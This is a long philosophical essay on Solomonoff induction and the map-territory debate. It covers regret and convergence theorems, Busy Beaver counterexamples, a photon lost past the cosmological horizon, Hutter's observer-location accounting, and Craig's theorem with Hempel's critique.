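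Sunehag and Hutter also suppose a hidden environment program produced the string. But they say that when only the prediction matters, the program an agent chooses is "only a representation of that prediction and not really a hypothesis". Shminux could say the same about every program in the sum. A realist can object that some of those programs might track things that never appear in their output, and that a string of forecasts describes such a program poorly.

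Van Fraassen, whom Sterkenburg quotes, described an ideal rule of induction that would support general conclusions "without recourse to anything outside the data", and thought no such rule existed. M almost fits this description, but the choice of machine comes from outside the data.

A realist may reply that the world is in x, since the predictor doesn't choose the symbols it receives. That is correct, but the weather forecaster's notebook already contained a territory in this limited sense, which shminux accepts and calls "observations".

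The map-only view has more difficulty explaining why anyone should trust M. Rathmanner and Hutter recommend M partly because they think every known physical system is computable, so its class of hypotheses includes essentially any natural environment. This is a claim about the world that isn't part of M's definition. Sterkenburg distinguishes two standards that a universal predictor might meet. The first refers to a source of the data, and requires the predictor to do almost as well as someone who knew the true mechanism behind the data, whatever it was. The second refers only to other prediction methods, and requires the predictor to do almost as well as any of them, whatever the data were.

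## Strings with a computable source and strings without one

Solomonoff's predictor, M, comes close to meeting both standards. The regret bound limits how much worse M can do than any other predictor ν in its class, whatever the string. By the convergence theorem, M's forecasts approach those of the true source, μ, if μ is computable. Both results follow from the dominance inequality, M(x) ≥ c × 2^(−K(ν)) × ν(x).

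### Never more than a fixed number of bits behind

A predictor's total logarithmic penalty on a string is −log₂ of the probability it gave to the whole string, as with the weather forecaster's week. Taking −log₂ of both sides of the dominance inequality gives

−log₂ M(x) ≤ −log₂ ν(x) + K(ν) + log₂(1/c).

The left side is M's total penalty, and −log₂ ν(x) is ν's total penalty on the same string. One predictor's regret relative to another is its total penalty minus the other's. In the forecaster's week, the person who always said 0.5 had a regret of 2.37 bits relative to the forecaster. M's regret relative to ν is at most K(ν) bits plus a constant that depends on the machine.

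Suppose K(ν) is 100 bits, and ignore the constant. After a million symbols, M can be at most 100 bits behind ν, or an average of 0.0001 bits per symbol. After a billion symbols, the limit is still 100 bits. The derivation doesn't depend on where x came from, so the limit is the same for a weather record, a page of typing, or a string that an adversary chose to make M predict badly.

Other mixtures have the same property. Sterkenburg (2026) proves in *Solomonoff Induction* that a mixture's regret relative to any of its members is at most −log₂ of that member's starting weight. If a predictor starts with an eighth of the weight, the mixture never falls more than 3 bits behind it.

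M can have low regret and still forecast poorly. On a long series of fair coin tosses, M's loss is about one bit per toss, and no computable predictor does much better. The bound also doesn't determine when M's extra loss occurs. M's total loss could match ν's for the first million symbols and exceed it by the full 100 bits afterwards.

### When a computable distribution generates the string

Now suppose that μ is computable and generates the string. M's regret relative to μ is at most K(μ) bits plus a constant on every string, so its average over the strings that μ might generate has the same bound.

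This average breaks up into one contribution for each symbol. If μ gives rain a probability of 0.8 tomorrow and M gives it 0.6, M's expected extra penalty is

0.8 × log₂(0.8/0.6) + 0.2 × log₂(0.2/0.4) ≈ 0.13 bits.

M will do better than μ if the day is dry, because it assigned a dry day a probability of 0.4 and μ assigned it 0.2. But M's extra penalty relative to μ, averaged using μ's probabilities, is never negative. For the same reason, the forecaster's best policy was to write down what she believed.

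A standard result, Pinsker's inequality, adds that the expected extra penalty is at least 2/ln 2 times the squared difference between the two forecasts. In the example, that is 2 × 0.04/0.693, or about 0.12 bits. Adding up all the symbols gives the convergence theorem:

expected sum of (M's probability − μ's probability)² ≤ (ln 2)/2 × K(μ) + a constant.

If K(μ) is 100 bits, the expected sum is at most about 35 over an infinite future. In expectation, M's probability differs from μ's by 0.1 or more at most about 3,500 times, and by 0.5 or more at most about 140 times. Since the expected sum is finite, the differences shrink to zero with probability 1, so M's forecasts eventually become practically the same as those of someone who knew μ from the start.

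The proof needs μ for two purposes. M's errors are distances from μ's probabilities, and averaging by μ ensures that no symbol's expected contribution is negative, so the contributions can't cancel out.

On a single string, two predictors can disagree forever even though their total penalties stay close. Suppose one gives the actual symbol a probability of 0.6 on odd days and 0.5 on even days, and the other does the reverse. Their total penalties never differ by more than about 0.26 bits, but their forecasts differ by 0.1 every day. The regret bound therefore doesn't by itself imply that two predictors will come to agree.

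### Which theorem people rely on

Hutter relies on the convergence theorem. He says his theory makes no assumption about the environment "except that it is sampled from a computable distribution", and concludes that sequence prediction has a universally optimal solution.

Özkural (2015), in *Ultimate Intelligence Part I*, argues that physics already guarantees this assumption. Finitely many parameters describe a finite quantum system, and the Bekenstein bound limits the entropy of any region with finite size and energy. He infers that μ is computable for every physical source, and says physicists have in effect proved that the theorem applies universally. But finite entropy doesn't guarantee that μ is computable. A coin toss has at most one bit of entropy, yet the coin's chance of heads could be a number that no program can calculate. Özkural could reply that no physical quantity has unlimited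 precision, in which case some computable distribution would at least be very close to the true one.

Even a computable source may be too complicated for the theorem to be of much use. If the shortest program for μ is a billion bits long, the limit on the sum of squared errors is about 350 million, and M's predictions could be off by 0.5 more than a billion times without exceeding it.

Yudkowsky relies on the regret bound instead. In his mailing-list thread *Berry's Paradox and universal distribution* (2009), Wei Dai objected that there is no reason to assume the universe is computable. Yudkowsky answered that Solomonoff's method doesn't assume this. It is meant to do as well as any computable distribution that a person could put over the universe. If a physicist works out her forecasts by a procedure that a computer could follow, the mixture already includes them, even if she is convinced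 that the laws of nature are uncomputable.

Two years later, the LessWrong writer cousin_it worked through the proof and agreed. In *Solomonoff Induction, by Shane Legg* (2011), cousin_it writes that a computable human can't beat M's accumulated logarithmic score by more than a constant, even if the universe "is uncomputable and loves the human".

This reading suits the map-only view, because it treats each ν as a way of forecasting rather than as a possible world. Sterkenburg compares it with an argument by the philosopher Hans Reichenbach, who accepted that nobody can prove induction will succeed but hoped to show that it succeeds if any method can. M likewise has a low penalty whenever some computable predictor does. A realist can still ask why any computable predictor should do well. The regret bound doesn't explain this, and the convergence theorem explains it only by assuming a computable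 source.

### A string that goes against every forecast

Dai looked for a string on which a simple predictor would do far better than M. Let each symbol be the one to which M assigned the lower probability. The string exists as a mathematical object, but no program can generate it, because M would then learn to predict it. Guessing the symbol M rates more likely is wrong every time, whereas at least one of two simple rules, always guessing 0 or always guessing 1, is right at least half the time.

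cousin_it (2011), in *Does Solomonoff always win*, explains how this is compatible with the regret bound by describing three games:

- Players state probabilities and receive logarithmic scores. Nobody using a computable method can beat M by more than a constant.
- Players start with some money and bet any part of it on the next symbol at even odds, without going into debt. This is the scoring game in another form, and nobody can end up with more than a constant multiple of what M would have.
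- Players guess the next symbol, winning a dollar if they are right and losing one if they are wrong. M can lose a dollar on every round while a simple rival breaks even.

M can lose the guessing game this badly because its forecasts on the hostile string get very close to 50 per cent, and even a tiny shortfall below 0.5 makes its guess wrong. If M gives the actual symbol a probability of 0.5 − ε, it loses at least 2.88ε bits more than a predictor that always assigns 0.5. In the earlier toy case, K was 4 bits for a fair coin, so, ignoring the constant, M's shortfalls soon become tiny and add up to no more than about 1.4 over the whole infinite string.

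One commenter thought the guessing game unfair for this reason, and another replied that real life can be unfair too, because people often have to act when they don't know. M's user can partly remedy this by tossing a coin when the forecast is close to 50 per cent. Because the string is already fixed, she can then expect to be right about half the time. The ignorant weather forecaster randomised in the same way to protect her calibration.

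Yudkowsky suspected that such examples work only because they assume an opponent far more intelligent than the predictor. He expected good probabilities to lead to good decisions in ordinary environments. But as cousin_it pointed out, calling the hostile strings unusual requires a way to weigh all possible strings, including uncomputable ones, and nobody has one.

### Putnam's two conditions

Putnam thought a universal inductive method should eventually detect every computable pattern, and that it had to be computable to count as a method. His construction against Carnap shows that no method can meet both conditions.

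Sterkenburg thinks M's incomputability undermines the claim that M is the best possible prediction method, because if the possible methods are the computable ones, M isn't one of them. The claim seems to avoid assumptions about nature by restricting only the competing methods to computable ones. The statistician Mark Schervish joked in 1985 that nature, as far as he knew, wasn't limited to the computable as statisticians are.

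Widening the class to the lower-semicomputable semimeasures would include M, but Sterkenburg finds this hard to justify. Predicting with M requires its forecasts, which are ratios that no program can approximate from below. Suppose a program could. It could then write 1s until it confirmed that M's probability for the next 1 was above 0.5, write a 0 instead, and start again. It would always reach the next 0 eventually, because otherwise it would write 1s forever, and M's forecasts converge on any computable string. The whole string would also be computable, so M's forecasts would have to converge on it, but M would have given infinitely many of the 0s a probability below 0.5.

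Theorists might consider a still wider class, such as all predictors whose forecasts a computer can approximate without knowing how close it is. This class includes M, but it also includes predictors that disagree with M at every step, and Sterkenburg shows that versions of Putnam's argument apply however wide the class is made. He also asks why anyone who gives up on computability should prefer M to a plain mixture of all the computable measures. That mixture also converges for every computable source, and its probabilities add up to 1.

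Yudkowsky's comparison still holds despite this criticism, because no computable predictor can beat M by more than a constant in logarithmic score. But it doesn't follow that anyone can match M, so M is better described as a limit on how well computable predictors can do than as a method for predicting.

### When none of the hypotheses is true

The convergence theorem assumes realizability, meaning that the true source is among the hypotheses the agent considers. *Nonparametric General Reinforcement Learning* (Leike, 2016) makes this assumption explicitly, taking the data to come from an unknown source in a known class whose members can be numbered 1, 2, 3 and so on.

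An agent whose hypotheses don't include the true source can repeatedly become almost certain of a falsehood. Suppose a coin is fair, but she considers only two hypotheses, that the chance of heads is 0.6 and that it is 0.4, with equal weights. Each head multiplies the odds on 0.6 by 1.5, and each tail divides them by 1.5. When heads are 20 ahead, the odds are about 3,300 to 1 in favor of 0.6. If tails later go 20 ahead, she will be just as certain of 0.4. Because the coin is fair, she will almost surely keep switching between the two forever.

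Her forecasts never settle down, and when she gives heads a 60 per cent chance, it still comes up half the time. The regret bound holds throughout, since her total log loss is never more than one bit above that of either hypothesis. But both hypotheses predict poorly, and in the long run her loss is about 0.03 bits per toss higher than that of someone who always says 0.5.

M includes the fair coin, so it avoids this failure. A harder test is a coin whose chance of heads, θ, is a number no program can calculate. For example, θ's binary digits might record which programs eventually halt. The distribution for this coin isn't in M's class, so the convergence theorem doesn't apply.

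M can still predict the coin well, because its class includes the statistician who starts with a uniform prior. She gives a particular sequence of n tosses with h heads a probability of 1/((n + 1) × C), where C is the number of such sequences. Someone who knows θ gives each of them the same probability, which is at most 1/C because the probabilities can't add up to more than 1. The statistician's regret relative to that person is therefore at most log₂(n + 1) bits, which is about 3.5 after ten tosses and 20 after a million. M's regret relative to that person exceeds hers by at most a fixed number of bits.

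This is weaker than the convergence theorem, because the limit grows as the tosses continue. But it grows so slowly that the average expected squared error per toss tends to zero. Realizability is sufficient for good prediction but not always necessary.

M does much worse on the binary digits of Chaitin's constant, the probability that a certain universal machine halts when it runs on random bits. No program can list these digits. A source that prints them gives each one a probability of 1, so someone who knew that source would have zero loss, while M loses about one bit per digit forever. The regret bound still holds, because every computable predictor loses about as much. If each digit appears twice in a row, M learns to copy the first of each pair, so it can use uncomputable information once that information has appeared in the string. A commenter on cousin_it's post suggested that a human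 with a device for solving the halting problem could calculate the digits and easily outperform M. But he didn't find this conclusive, since M had no such device.

Dai tried to find a prior over a larger class of hypotheses that would include uncomputable universes, but came to think that every attempt must fail. For any probability distribution P, there is an alphabetically first string to which P gives less than some tiny but easily described probability. That description picks out the string in a few words, so a truly universal prior ought to give the string a reasonable weight, but P doesn't. The argument resembles Berry's paradox about the smallest number that nobody can define in fewer than a given number of words. Dai also gives a version in which, for any P that a mathematical language can define, a slightly richer language can define a distribution that P doesn't dominate.

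### Busy Beavers and the distant future

Dai's best-known example uses the Busy Beaver numbers. BB(n) is the largest number of steps that an n-state Turing machine, started on a blank tape, can run before halting. The first five values are 1, 6, 21, 107 and 47,176,870, and the sixth is too large to write out. No program can compute BB(n) for every n, because we could use it to solve the halting problem by running each n-state machine for BB(n) steps and checking whether it had halted.

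Dai's string has BB(1) ones and then a zero, BB(2) ones and then a zero, and so on. He asks how likely it is, partway through a long run of 1s, that another 0 will ever appear. A mathematician who recognises the string stays confident that one will, because every Busy Beaver number is finite. M gives some weight to the simple hypothesis that only 1s will follow, and that weight grows as the run continues. Dai claims that M's probability of another 0 comes arbitrarily close to zero.

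Yudkowsky replied that the mathematician is computable, so the mixture already includes her forecasts of the next symbol. His reply and the argument he was answering can both be right, because we can infer very little from someone's forecasts of the next symbol about what they expect to happen eventually.

Suppose a believer and a doubter watch a run of 1s. After n 1s, the believer gives a probability of 1/(n + 2) that the next symbol is 0, as the statistician with a uniform prior does. The doubter gives a probability of 1/(n + 2)². After a million 1s, the believer's probability is about one in a million and the doubter's is about one in a trillion, so they both expect another 1. But the believer is certain that a 0 will come some day, while the doubter puts the chance of a 0 ever coming at about one in a million.

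The logarithmic score hardly distinguishes them. While the 1s continue, the doubter moves ahead, by about 19 bits after a million symbols. If a 0 then arrives, the believer finishes exactly one bit ahead, however long the run was, because the believer gave the run followed by the 0 twice the probability that the doubter did.

The regret bound limits penalties only for symbols that have arrived. "Another 0 will come" is a claim about infinitely many future symbols, so no finite number of 1s can refute it. M can therefore predict the symbols of Dai's string very well and still assign a probability close to 1 to a false claim.

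This is awkward for shminux, who judges models by their predictions. The believer and the doubter disagree only about future observations, and the doubter has the better record for as long as the 1s continue. A realist can say that the believer was right all along, but shminux can say only that an observation may one day favour her.

Yudkowsky also questioned whether the mathematician's beliefs were consistent. She can't be sure that a 0 will come and also think, for every number she can name, that the run will almost certainly be longer, because her probabilities for where the 0 first appears have to add up to her probability that it appears at all. The believer meets this condition, so it doesn't rule out Dai's question.

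Dai also turned the example into a betting game, with a string that uses BB(1), BB(2), BB(4), BB(8) and so on. A bet on 1 always pays 2⁻¹⁰⁰ of a unit, and a bet on 0 pays one unit if the next symbol is 0 and nothing otherwise. After the first few runs, a human who knows the string should always bet on 1, because each run is so long that these small payments add up to far more than one unit. Someone who bets by M's probabilities will sometimes switch to 0, for example when the current run is exactly twice as long as the previous one. M gives a probability above 2⁻¹⁰⁰ to the run ending at such an easily described length, but the later runs never end there. By Dai's reasoning, this bettor's losses relative to the human grow without limit.

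A person can also act on probabilities that she can't calculate. If she thinks the next symbol is 0 with probability 1/BB(100), and a correct guess of 0 pays BB(101), she knows that the bet is worth more than one unit without knowing either number. She could reason like this at every step, following rules that a computer could carry out, without her probabilities forming a computable measure. Yudkowsky's claim that M covers all computable reasoning therefore needs a qualification, because the regret bound covers only reasoning that produces a numerical forecast for each symbol.

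### Random strings on which some versions of M fail

Even with a computable source, the convergence theorem guarantees convergence only with probability 1. Some versions of M fail to converge on some strings that are random with respect to μ in Per Martin-Löf's sense, which roughly means that the strings pass every randomness test a computer could apply. Textbooks had claimed that M converges on every such string. Hutter (2003), in *An Open Problem Regarding the Convergence of Universal A Priori Probability*, asked whether this was true, and he and the mathematician Andrej Muchnik later showed that in general it isn't.

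If the source is a fair coin, for example, there is a string of tosses that passes every such test for randomness, but one of these versions of M gives forecasts that keep straying from 50 per cent on it. Such strings have a total probability of zero. The tests don't rule them out because M's forecasts can't be calculated, so a computer can't confirm that the forecasts have strayed.

The regret bound allows this because M's gains and losses relative to the fair coin can cancel out, as they did for the two predictors that took turns forecasting 0.6 and 0.5. Sterkenburg reports a related result that doesn't involve a source. For any two versions of M, there are strings on which their forecasts never come to agree, so the choice of machine never stops mattering on those strings. A computable source produces such a string with probability zero.

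### What the true source is

The μ in the convergence theorem is a probability distribution over strings of observations, and it need not describe anything that might produce them. Draws from Pólya's urn produce any given string with the same probability as tosses of a coin whose chance of heads was picked at random between 0 and 1, so the two processes have the same μ. M's forecasts converge to the right ones in both cases, without distinguishing an urn from a coin.

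A realist means more than this by a territory. She thinks there is a fact about whether there were balls or a coin, even if no further draw or toss could reveal it. The theorem holds whether or not there is such a fact. Hutter also allows μ to describe somebody's incomplete information, and in that case the true source is itself partly a map.

The theorem can also be read without assuming a true source. Sterkenburg mentions this reading but doesn't pursue it, partly because it is harder to apply to semimeasures like M. The proof shows that every computable μ assigns probability 1 to the set of strings on which M's forecasts approach μ's. If μ represents only a person's beliefs, she should be certain that M's forecasts will approach hers, a conclusion de Finetti could accept without believing in chances.

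On this reading, the theorem no longer guarantees that M's forecasts will be right. One person may be sure that a coin's tosses are independent with a 50 per cent chance of heads, and another that the chance is 80 per cent. Each should be certain that M's forecasts will approach her own. If heads keeps coming up 60 per cent of the time in no particular order, both will be wrong, because M's forecasts will approach 60 per cent.

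## A photon that no one can ever observe again

In *The Useful Idea of Truth*, Yudkowsky describes a disagreement that no observation will settle, unlike the one between the believer and the doubter who watched a run of 1s, which a single 0 would settle. Someone on Earth fires a photon, a particle of light, into the empty space between galaxies. Because the universe is expanding, the photon eventually crosses the cosmological horizon. Even if a mirror then sent it straight back, the space in between would expand too fast for it ever to reach Earth. From then on, "the photon still exists" and "the photon has vanished" predict the same observations for everyone on Earth, forever.

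Yudkowsky uses the photon against verificationism, the doctrine that a sentence is meaningless unless its truth would make some difference to what people experience. He has some sympathy for the doctrine. He imagines a literature professor who teaches that certain authors are "post-utopians" because their books show "colonial alienation". The students give the right answers in the exam, but the two phrases may be connected only to each other. Asking what a reader would notice if an author weren't a post-utopian is a good way to catch this. But Yudkowsky doesn't think every meaningful sentence has to pass this check, because claims about the photon would fail it.

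He thinks it is true that the photon continues and false that it vanishes, and he hopes his readers will agree. He argues that a vanishing photon would violate the conservation of energy and behave unlike every photon people can see. The point about energy is shaky, since light already loses energy as the universe expands. The second point is better, but people have only checked photons they could observe, and those can't directly show what happens to one that nobody can observe.

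### A ship instead of a photon

Yudkowsky adds that such questions can matter to a decision. Suppose people are thinking of sending a ship at nearly the speed of light to colonise a distant cluster of galaxies, and the ship will cross the horizon before it slows down. If they thought it would stop existing on the way, they wouldn't send it.

If the launch takes resources worth one unit and a thriving colony is worth 1,000, the ship is worth sending as long as its chance of surviving and founding the colony is above one in a thousand. Planners' forecasts of their own observations don't settle whether to send it. Two planners could agree about everything any telescope on Earth will ever show and still disagree about the launch, because one thinks ships survive the crossing and the other doesn't.

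A defender of the map-only view can argue that the colonists will have observations too, so "They will see a new sun" is a forecast even if nobody on Earth can check it. An astronomer beyond the horizon might likewise detect the photon. But this reply goes beyond the view as Shminux held it. Shminux judged models by tests that other people could repeat, and nobody can record the colonists' observations alongside the planners' forecasts.

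It may be better to give the colony an entry in the planner's model, as the onlooker did with Sally's marble. The planner then prefers plans that lead to a thriving colony. A realist will ask why she doesn't just write "the colony is thriving" in her notes and save the cost of the ship. She can answer that her model has separate entries for the colony and her notes, and predicts that editing the notes won't produce colonists. She can therefore make the same choice as a realist with the same probabilities. They disagree over whether there is a fact, once the ship has gone, about whether she chose well.

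### Keeping the photon as bookkeeping

The equations that describe light have no term for whether anyone on Earth can still see it. To make the photon vanish, a physicist would have to add an exception specifying where the horizon is and whose horizon counts. This exception would make the model longer without improving any forecast, which gives a map-only thinker a reason to keep the photon.

Worley comes close to this position in the comments on *The Map-Territory Distinction Creates Confusion*. He compares a complete, observer-free description of the universe with things outside our Hubble volume, roughly the region in which galaxies recede from us more slowly than light. He thinks people can know about such a description only by hypothesising that it might exist.

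The bookkeeping reply explains why people keep talking about the photon, but it has trouble explaining why they should believe in it. People usually trust simple models because such models have predicted well. The commenter gjm, discussing Yudkowsky's dialogue on Solomonoff induction, defends preferring shorter programs as a heuristic that has worked well so far. But the model with the exception has predicted exactly as well as the model without it, and always will. The simpler model's only remaining advantage is that it is shorter, which a map-only thinker can treat as a convenience. Realists want to treat that shortness as evidence about the photon, so they need a further reason to think that shorter descriptions are more likely to be true even of things nobody can observe.

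### Three programs with identical output

Solomonoff induction seems well suited to this case, because it measures simplicity in bits. Suppose three programs print everything an observer on Earth will ever see, with these made-up lengths:

| Program | Length | Weight relative to the first |
|---|---|---|
| Physical laws and the observer's location | 1,000 bits | 1 |
| The same, with a clause deleting photons that can't come back | 1,020 bits | about 1/1,000,000 |
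| A rule that yields the observations directly, with no model of a world | 1,100 bits | about 1/10³⁰ |

Longer programs get less weight, so the clause reduces the second program's weight by a factor of 2²⁰. The method therefore seems to favour the photon's survival by a million to one.

But the method only adds these weights together, and all three count towards the same next symbol because all three programs print it. If the lengths were swapped, so that the program with the clause had 1,000 bits and the one without it had 1,020, the total and every forecast would be the same. A program's contribution to M depends on its length and its output, not on what else it computes along the way.

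Someone could still treat the relative weights as her probabilities for what happened to the photon. Evidence normally changes such odds because one hypothesis predicts it better than another. Here both hypotheses give each new symbol the same probability, so the odds stay at their initial million to one however many symbols she sees.

The odds therefore depend entirely on the machine. On a universal machine with a built-in instruction to compute only what the output requires, the program that drops the photon might be shorter. In most disputes, a long enough record can outweigh the choice of machine, but here no record can.

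The case for keeping the photon also depends on ignoring running time. A program that tracks the lost photon forever does endless work that never affects the output, but Solomonoff's weighting doesn't penalize this. Many compilers remove calculations whose results a program never uses. gjm thought it plausible that programs needing more computation should count as less probable. Under such a weighting, the computation saved by dropping the photon might outweigh the extra clause needed to drop it. A realist would find it strange for the photon's existence to depend on whether people measure a program's length or its running time.

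### "Solomonoff's solipsism"

The table assumes that the first program contains a world. The forum post *Solomonoff's solipsism* denied that any of Solomonoff's hypotheses contain one. It claimed that the method gives zero probability to anything other than solipsism, the view that nothing exists beyond one's own experience. It argued that every hypothesis is a one-dimensional sequence of states, each with one successor, and so cannot contain other people or places. Its author later limited the claim to deterministic computing.

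A commenter replied that the post had confused models with their predictions. A model might include general laws, 13.7 billion years of history, and an observer with a particular set of senses, yet predict only that the next bit is 0 with probability 0.9. A model that predicts a sequence doesn't have to be a sequence itself. A model this detailed is long, so its weight is tiny but not zero. The commenter also thought the appeal to deterministic computing was irrelevant, because deterministic and nondeterministic Turing machines can compute the same functions.

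The discussion then turned to whether the larger reality was optional, since the original method does not refer to it. The commenter answered that a hypothesis can be any computable model that predicts the sequence, including one that would also describe a larger reality if queried about it. Infinitely many such models always fit the data.

This refutes the claim about zero probability. But nobody using M queries its programs. The first program in the table might store the photon's position on its scratch tape, but M's forecasts depend only on the output tape. To find the photon, someone would have to know how the first program represents photons and write a second program to read the scratch tape.

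The commenter accepted that a simpler program might predict the same observations without modelling any other reality. But he suspected that a general model of the universe, with a "you are here" marker of fixed size, would stay close to the shortest possible program.

### What it costs to say "you are here"

Hutter (2009), in *A Complete Theory of Everything (will be subjective)*, makes that suggestion quantitative. He splits a theory into two programs, one that generates a universe and one that extracts from it what a particular observer perceives. To avoid arguments about human minds, he suggests thinking of the observer as a video camera. He then chooses the pair of programs with the smallest total length that reproduces all the observations so far.

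He includes the second program because the shortest description of a universe can be useless by itself. If someone writes the counting numbers in binary and joins them into one string, 11011100101..., the string will contain every finite pattern. If the history of our universe can be written as a finite string, it is in there too, and a very short program prints the string that contains it. But nobody can predict anything from that string without knowing where to look, and specifying the place takes about as many bits as writing out the history.

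In an ordinary universe, specifying an observer's location takes few bits compared with specifying the laws of physics. Hutter estimates that about 3 × 10²² stars have ever existed, so 75 bits are enough to pick out the Sun. Another 3 bits pick out the Earth from eight planets, and 33 pick out one person from seven billion, for a total of 111 bits. He guesses that a program for the known laws of physics would fill about ten pages, or 20,000 bytes, and that the shortest version might be a tenth of that, or 16,000 bits. The location would add less than one per cent to that length.

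The 111 bits only identify a person. Hutter's second program must also turn what is happening around her into the signals she receives, and he leaves this out of his estimate. He also leaves out the results of random quantum events, which would need a huge number of extra bits. A program with no world model would also need bits for the random events, but it wouldn't need a description of the observer's eyes and nerves. The "you are here" is therefore probably a good deal longer than 111 bits, though it doesn't grow as the observations accumulate.

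Hutter applies the same accounting to astronomy. Putting the Sun at the centre simplifies the model of the planets, but astronomers watch from the Earth, so the second program needs a change of coordinates. If both models fit the data perfectly, the Sun-centred one is better only if it saves more bits in the first program than it adds in the second.

For the photon, Hutter's rule would choose the first program in the table, because it is 20 bits shorter than the second. Unlike M, the rule gives an answer, though that answer still depends on the machine. Under his split, the clause that deletes the photon from the universe is also wasteful, because the program that extracts the observations already leaves out whatever the observer can't see.

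It is less clear that the split favours realism. Hutter describes the string of observations as the only thing given and everything built on it as "imagination". Yet he also assumes an objective world that exists independently of any particular observer. He tentatively suggests that a non-trivial universe program in the best pair might be evidence for an objective reality. A map-only thinker can answer that the best compression of her observations happens to have two parts. Anyone can merge the two programs into one that prints the same symbols, and the symbols don't show which part of the computation is the universe and which is the observer.

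### What would make a program about a photon

TAG, who argued that chance could be in both the map and the territory, has the more basic objection that an equation's mathematical form doesn't show what it is about. A physicist knows that F = ma gives force as mass times acceleration, but P = IV, which gives electrical power as current times voltage, has the same form. Students learn from their teachers which equation is about force, because they couldn't work it out from the letters.

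A program's connection to the world is less direct than an equation's. A programmer may name a variable MASS to help other programmers, but changing the name to nonsense doesn't change what the program does. Machine code consists of instructions such as adding 1 to a register. TAG argues that to find electrons in it, someone would have to recover the mathematics from the instructions and then decide what the mathematics describes, and that there is no general procedure for either step. If a program uses rounded numbers, it is unclear whether it describes a world with rounded quantities or approximates one without them. TAG concludes that Solomonoff induction can only predict if it is purely formal, and that describing reality requires human interpretation, which would make it no longer purely formal.

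One commenter on the forum accepted most of this, but argued that the hypotheses are best thought of as maps, or as ways of reasoning, and that modelling the entire universe is just one way to reason about what comes next. TAG called this the modest, mainstream reading of the method and said the objection was aimed at more ambitious claims. TAG had also complained that a program can't express the thought that the world might be uncomputable. Another reply was that language models are programs, and GPT-4 can write that thought down. TAG answered that Solomonoff's predictor isn't making statements in English.

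Realists could try to explain reference causally, as some do for Sally's belief about her marble. The person who fired the photon can still think about it after it crosses the horizon, because she means the one that left her lamp. But Solomonoff's programs were all in the sum before any light arrived, and observations only eliminate those whose output doesn't match. Nothing in the world caused the surviving program to contain an entry for this photon. A realist might reply that surviving this elimination is enough for the entry to refer, much as natural selection can give an eye its purpose without a designer. This would help with photons that reach the observer, but observations can't select for an entry about a photon that never will.

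### Craig's theorem

In the 1950s, philosophers of science considered whether a theory needs anything beyond its output if only the output counts. Carl Hempel set out an argument that it doesn't, which he called the theoretician's dilemma. Mapping Ignorance's *On theory and observation (1)* (2022) quotes it. Scientists use theoretical terms such as "electron" to get from some observations to others. If the terms succeed, a law could connect the observations directly, so the terms are unnecessary, and if they fail, they are unnecessary anyway.

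The logician William Craig had proved that such a replacement exists. Ketland, in *Craig’s Theorem*, gives a short version of the proof. It starts with a formal theory whose vocabulary divides into observational and theoretical terms:

1. A computer derives the theory's consequences one after another and keeps only those without theoretical terms.
2. It repeats each of these as many times as its place in the list, so that the third sentence, A, becomes "A and A and A".
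3. These repetitive sentences become the axioms of a new theory.

The repetition doesn't change what the axioms mean, but it lets a person check whether a given sentence is one of them. She counts the copies in the sentence, runs the computer that far down the list, and checks whether the sentences match. Without the repetition, she might wait forever for the sentence to turn up. The new theory has exactly the same observational consequences as the old one and contains no theoretical terms.

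Suppose one physicist believes that photons continue past the horizon, another believes that they vanish there, and their theories otherwise agree. The two theories have the same observational consequences, so Craig's method turns them into equivalent theories that don't mention the photon. This seems to be what shminux wanted.

In *The Theoretician's Dilemma*, Hempel (1958) accepted the theorem but thought scientists would lose too much by using it. The method always produces infinitely many axioms, even when a few would do, and no one could work with them or get new ideas from them. Ketland adds that the new theory is parasitic, because people need the original to generate its axioms. Even van Fraassen, who doesn't require belief in electrons, dismissed the new theory as a "hobbled and hamstrung" version of the original.

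Hempel also argued that some predictions would disappear. In his example, white phosphorus smells of garlic, dissolves in turpentine, vegetable oils and ether, and burns the skin. It also ignites at 30 °C. A chemist who finds all five symptoms in a sample infers that it is white phosphorus, and so expects it to ignite in air warmer than 30 °C. But neither conclusion follows deductively from the symptoms, since other substances might share them. The simplified theory therefore has no observational consequences except truths of logic, and Craig's version of it is empty.

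The example shows that a list of deductive consequences can leave out useful predictions, but probabilities restore them. Suppose that out of a million samples, 10,000 are white phosphorus, and all of these have the five symptoms and ignite. Another 99 samples have the symptoms by chance and don't ignite. A chemist with no word for phosphorus can record that 10,000 of the 10,099 samples with the symptoms ignited, and predict a fire with a probability of 99 per cent. *Craig's Theorem and Scientific Instrumentalism* also rejects the argument that Craig's version of a theory loses inductive power, but holds that the version may lose some of the original theory's power to explain.

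Without the word "phosphorus", the chemist needs a longer description. Six yes-or-no properties have 64 possible combinations, so a full table of their probabilities needs 63 numbers. If the properties are independent once she knows whether a sample is phosphorus, 13 numbers are enough: one for how common phosphorus is, and two for each property. With 20 properties, the table needs more than a million numbers and the model with phosphorus needs 41. A map-only thinker therefore has good reason to keep the word, and Solomonoff's weighting favours programs that use such shortcuts. The photon past the horizon does not shorten the description, though including it adds no length to a model that already has photons.

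Hempel also considered Ramsey's method, which replaces terms like "white phosphorus" with phrases like "some property such that anything with it smells of garlic". The result is one long sentence that preserves the observational consequences. But the sentence still asserts that there is such a property, so Hempel thought the method only appeared to avoid hypothetical entities.

According to Hempel, saying that a physical theory's particles exist amounts to saying that the theory is true, and we can test both claims through the theory's observable consequences. This helps the realist with ordinary photons, but the theory in which photons vanish past the horizon passes all the same tests. Lutz's *On Hempel on Hempel* quotes Hempel as later calling the general picture of theories he used in such work misleading, though "not strictly untenable".

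### Two agents inside a grid

The commenter who pressed Worley with the Game of Life also wrote a dialogue in which one agent in the grid, A, tells another, B, that there is a complete list of which cells are on and off. B asks her to recite it. She can't, but she says she is 99.99 per cent sure that the entries always obey four particular rules, and that certain experiments correspond to certain patterns in them. B replies that if A can't recite every entry, there is no list and A is talking nonsense.

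The commenter, who sided with A, wanted to refute the claim that a "God's-eye view" of the world is a confused idea, like a number just like 6 except that it is prime. He thought the idea made sense, even though nobody inside the world can have such a view, much as people can prove things about an enormous prime number without being able to write down its digits.

Worley preferred to give B a different last line. His B says that A constructed her list from inside the grid, so it is only an inference, and anything she builds on it may be wrong. The commenter objected that this point is about certainty and applies equally to the claim that 7 is prime. The objection is fair, since A never claimed to be certain.

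Part of the disagreement comes from the word "list". A memory made of m cells has 2ᵐ possible states, while the whole grid has 2^(N²), so no smaller part of the grid can record whatever state the whole might be in. B is right that the grid doesn't contain a list if a list has to be a written record, but A is right if "list" only means that each cell is either on or off. One commenter made this distinction by saying that the bits exist but the view of them doesn't.

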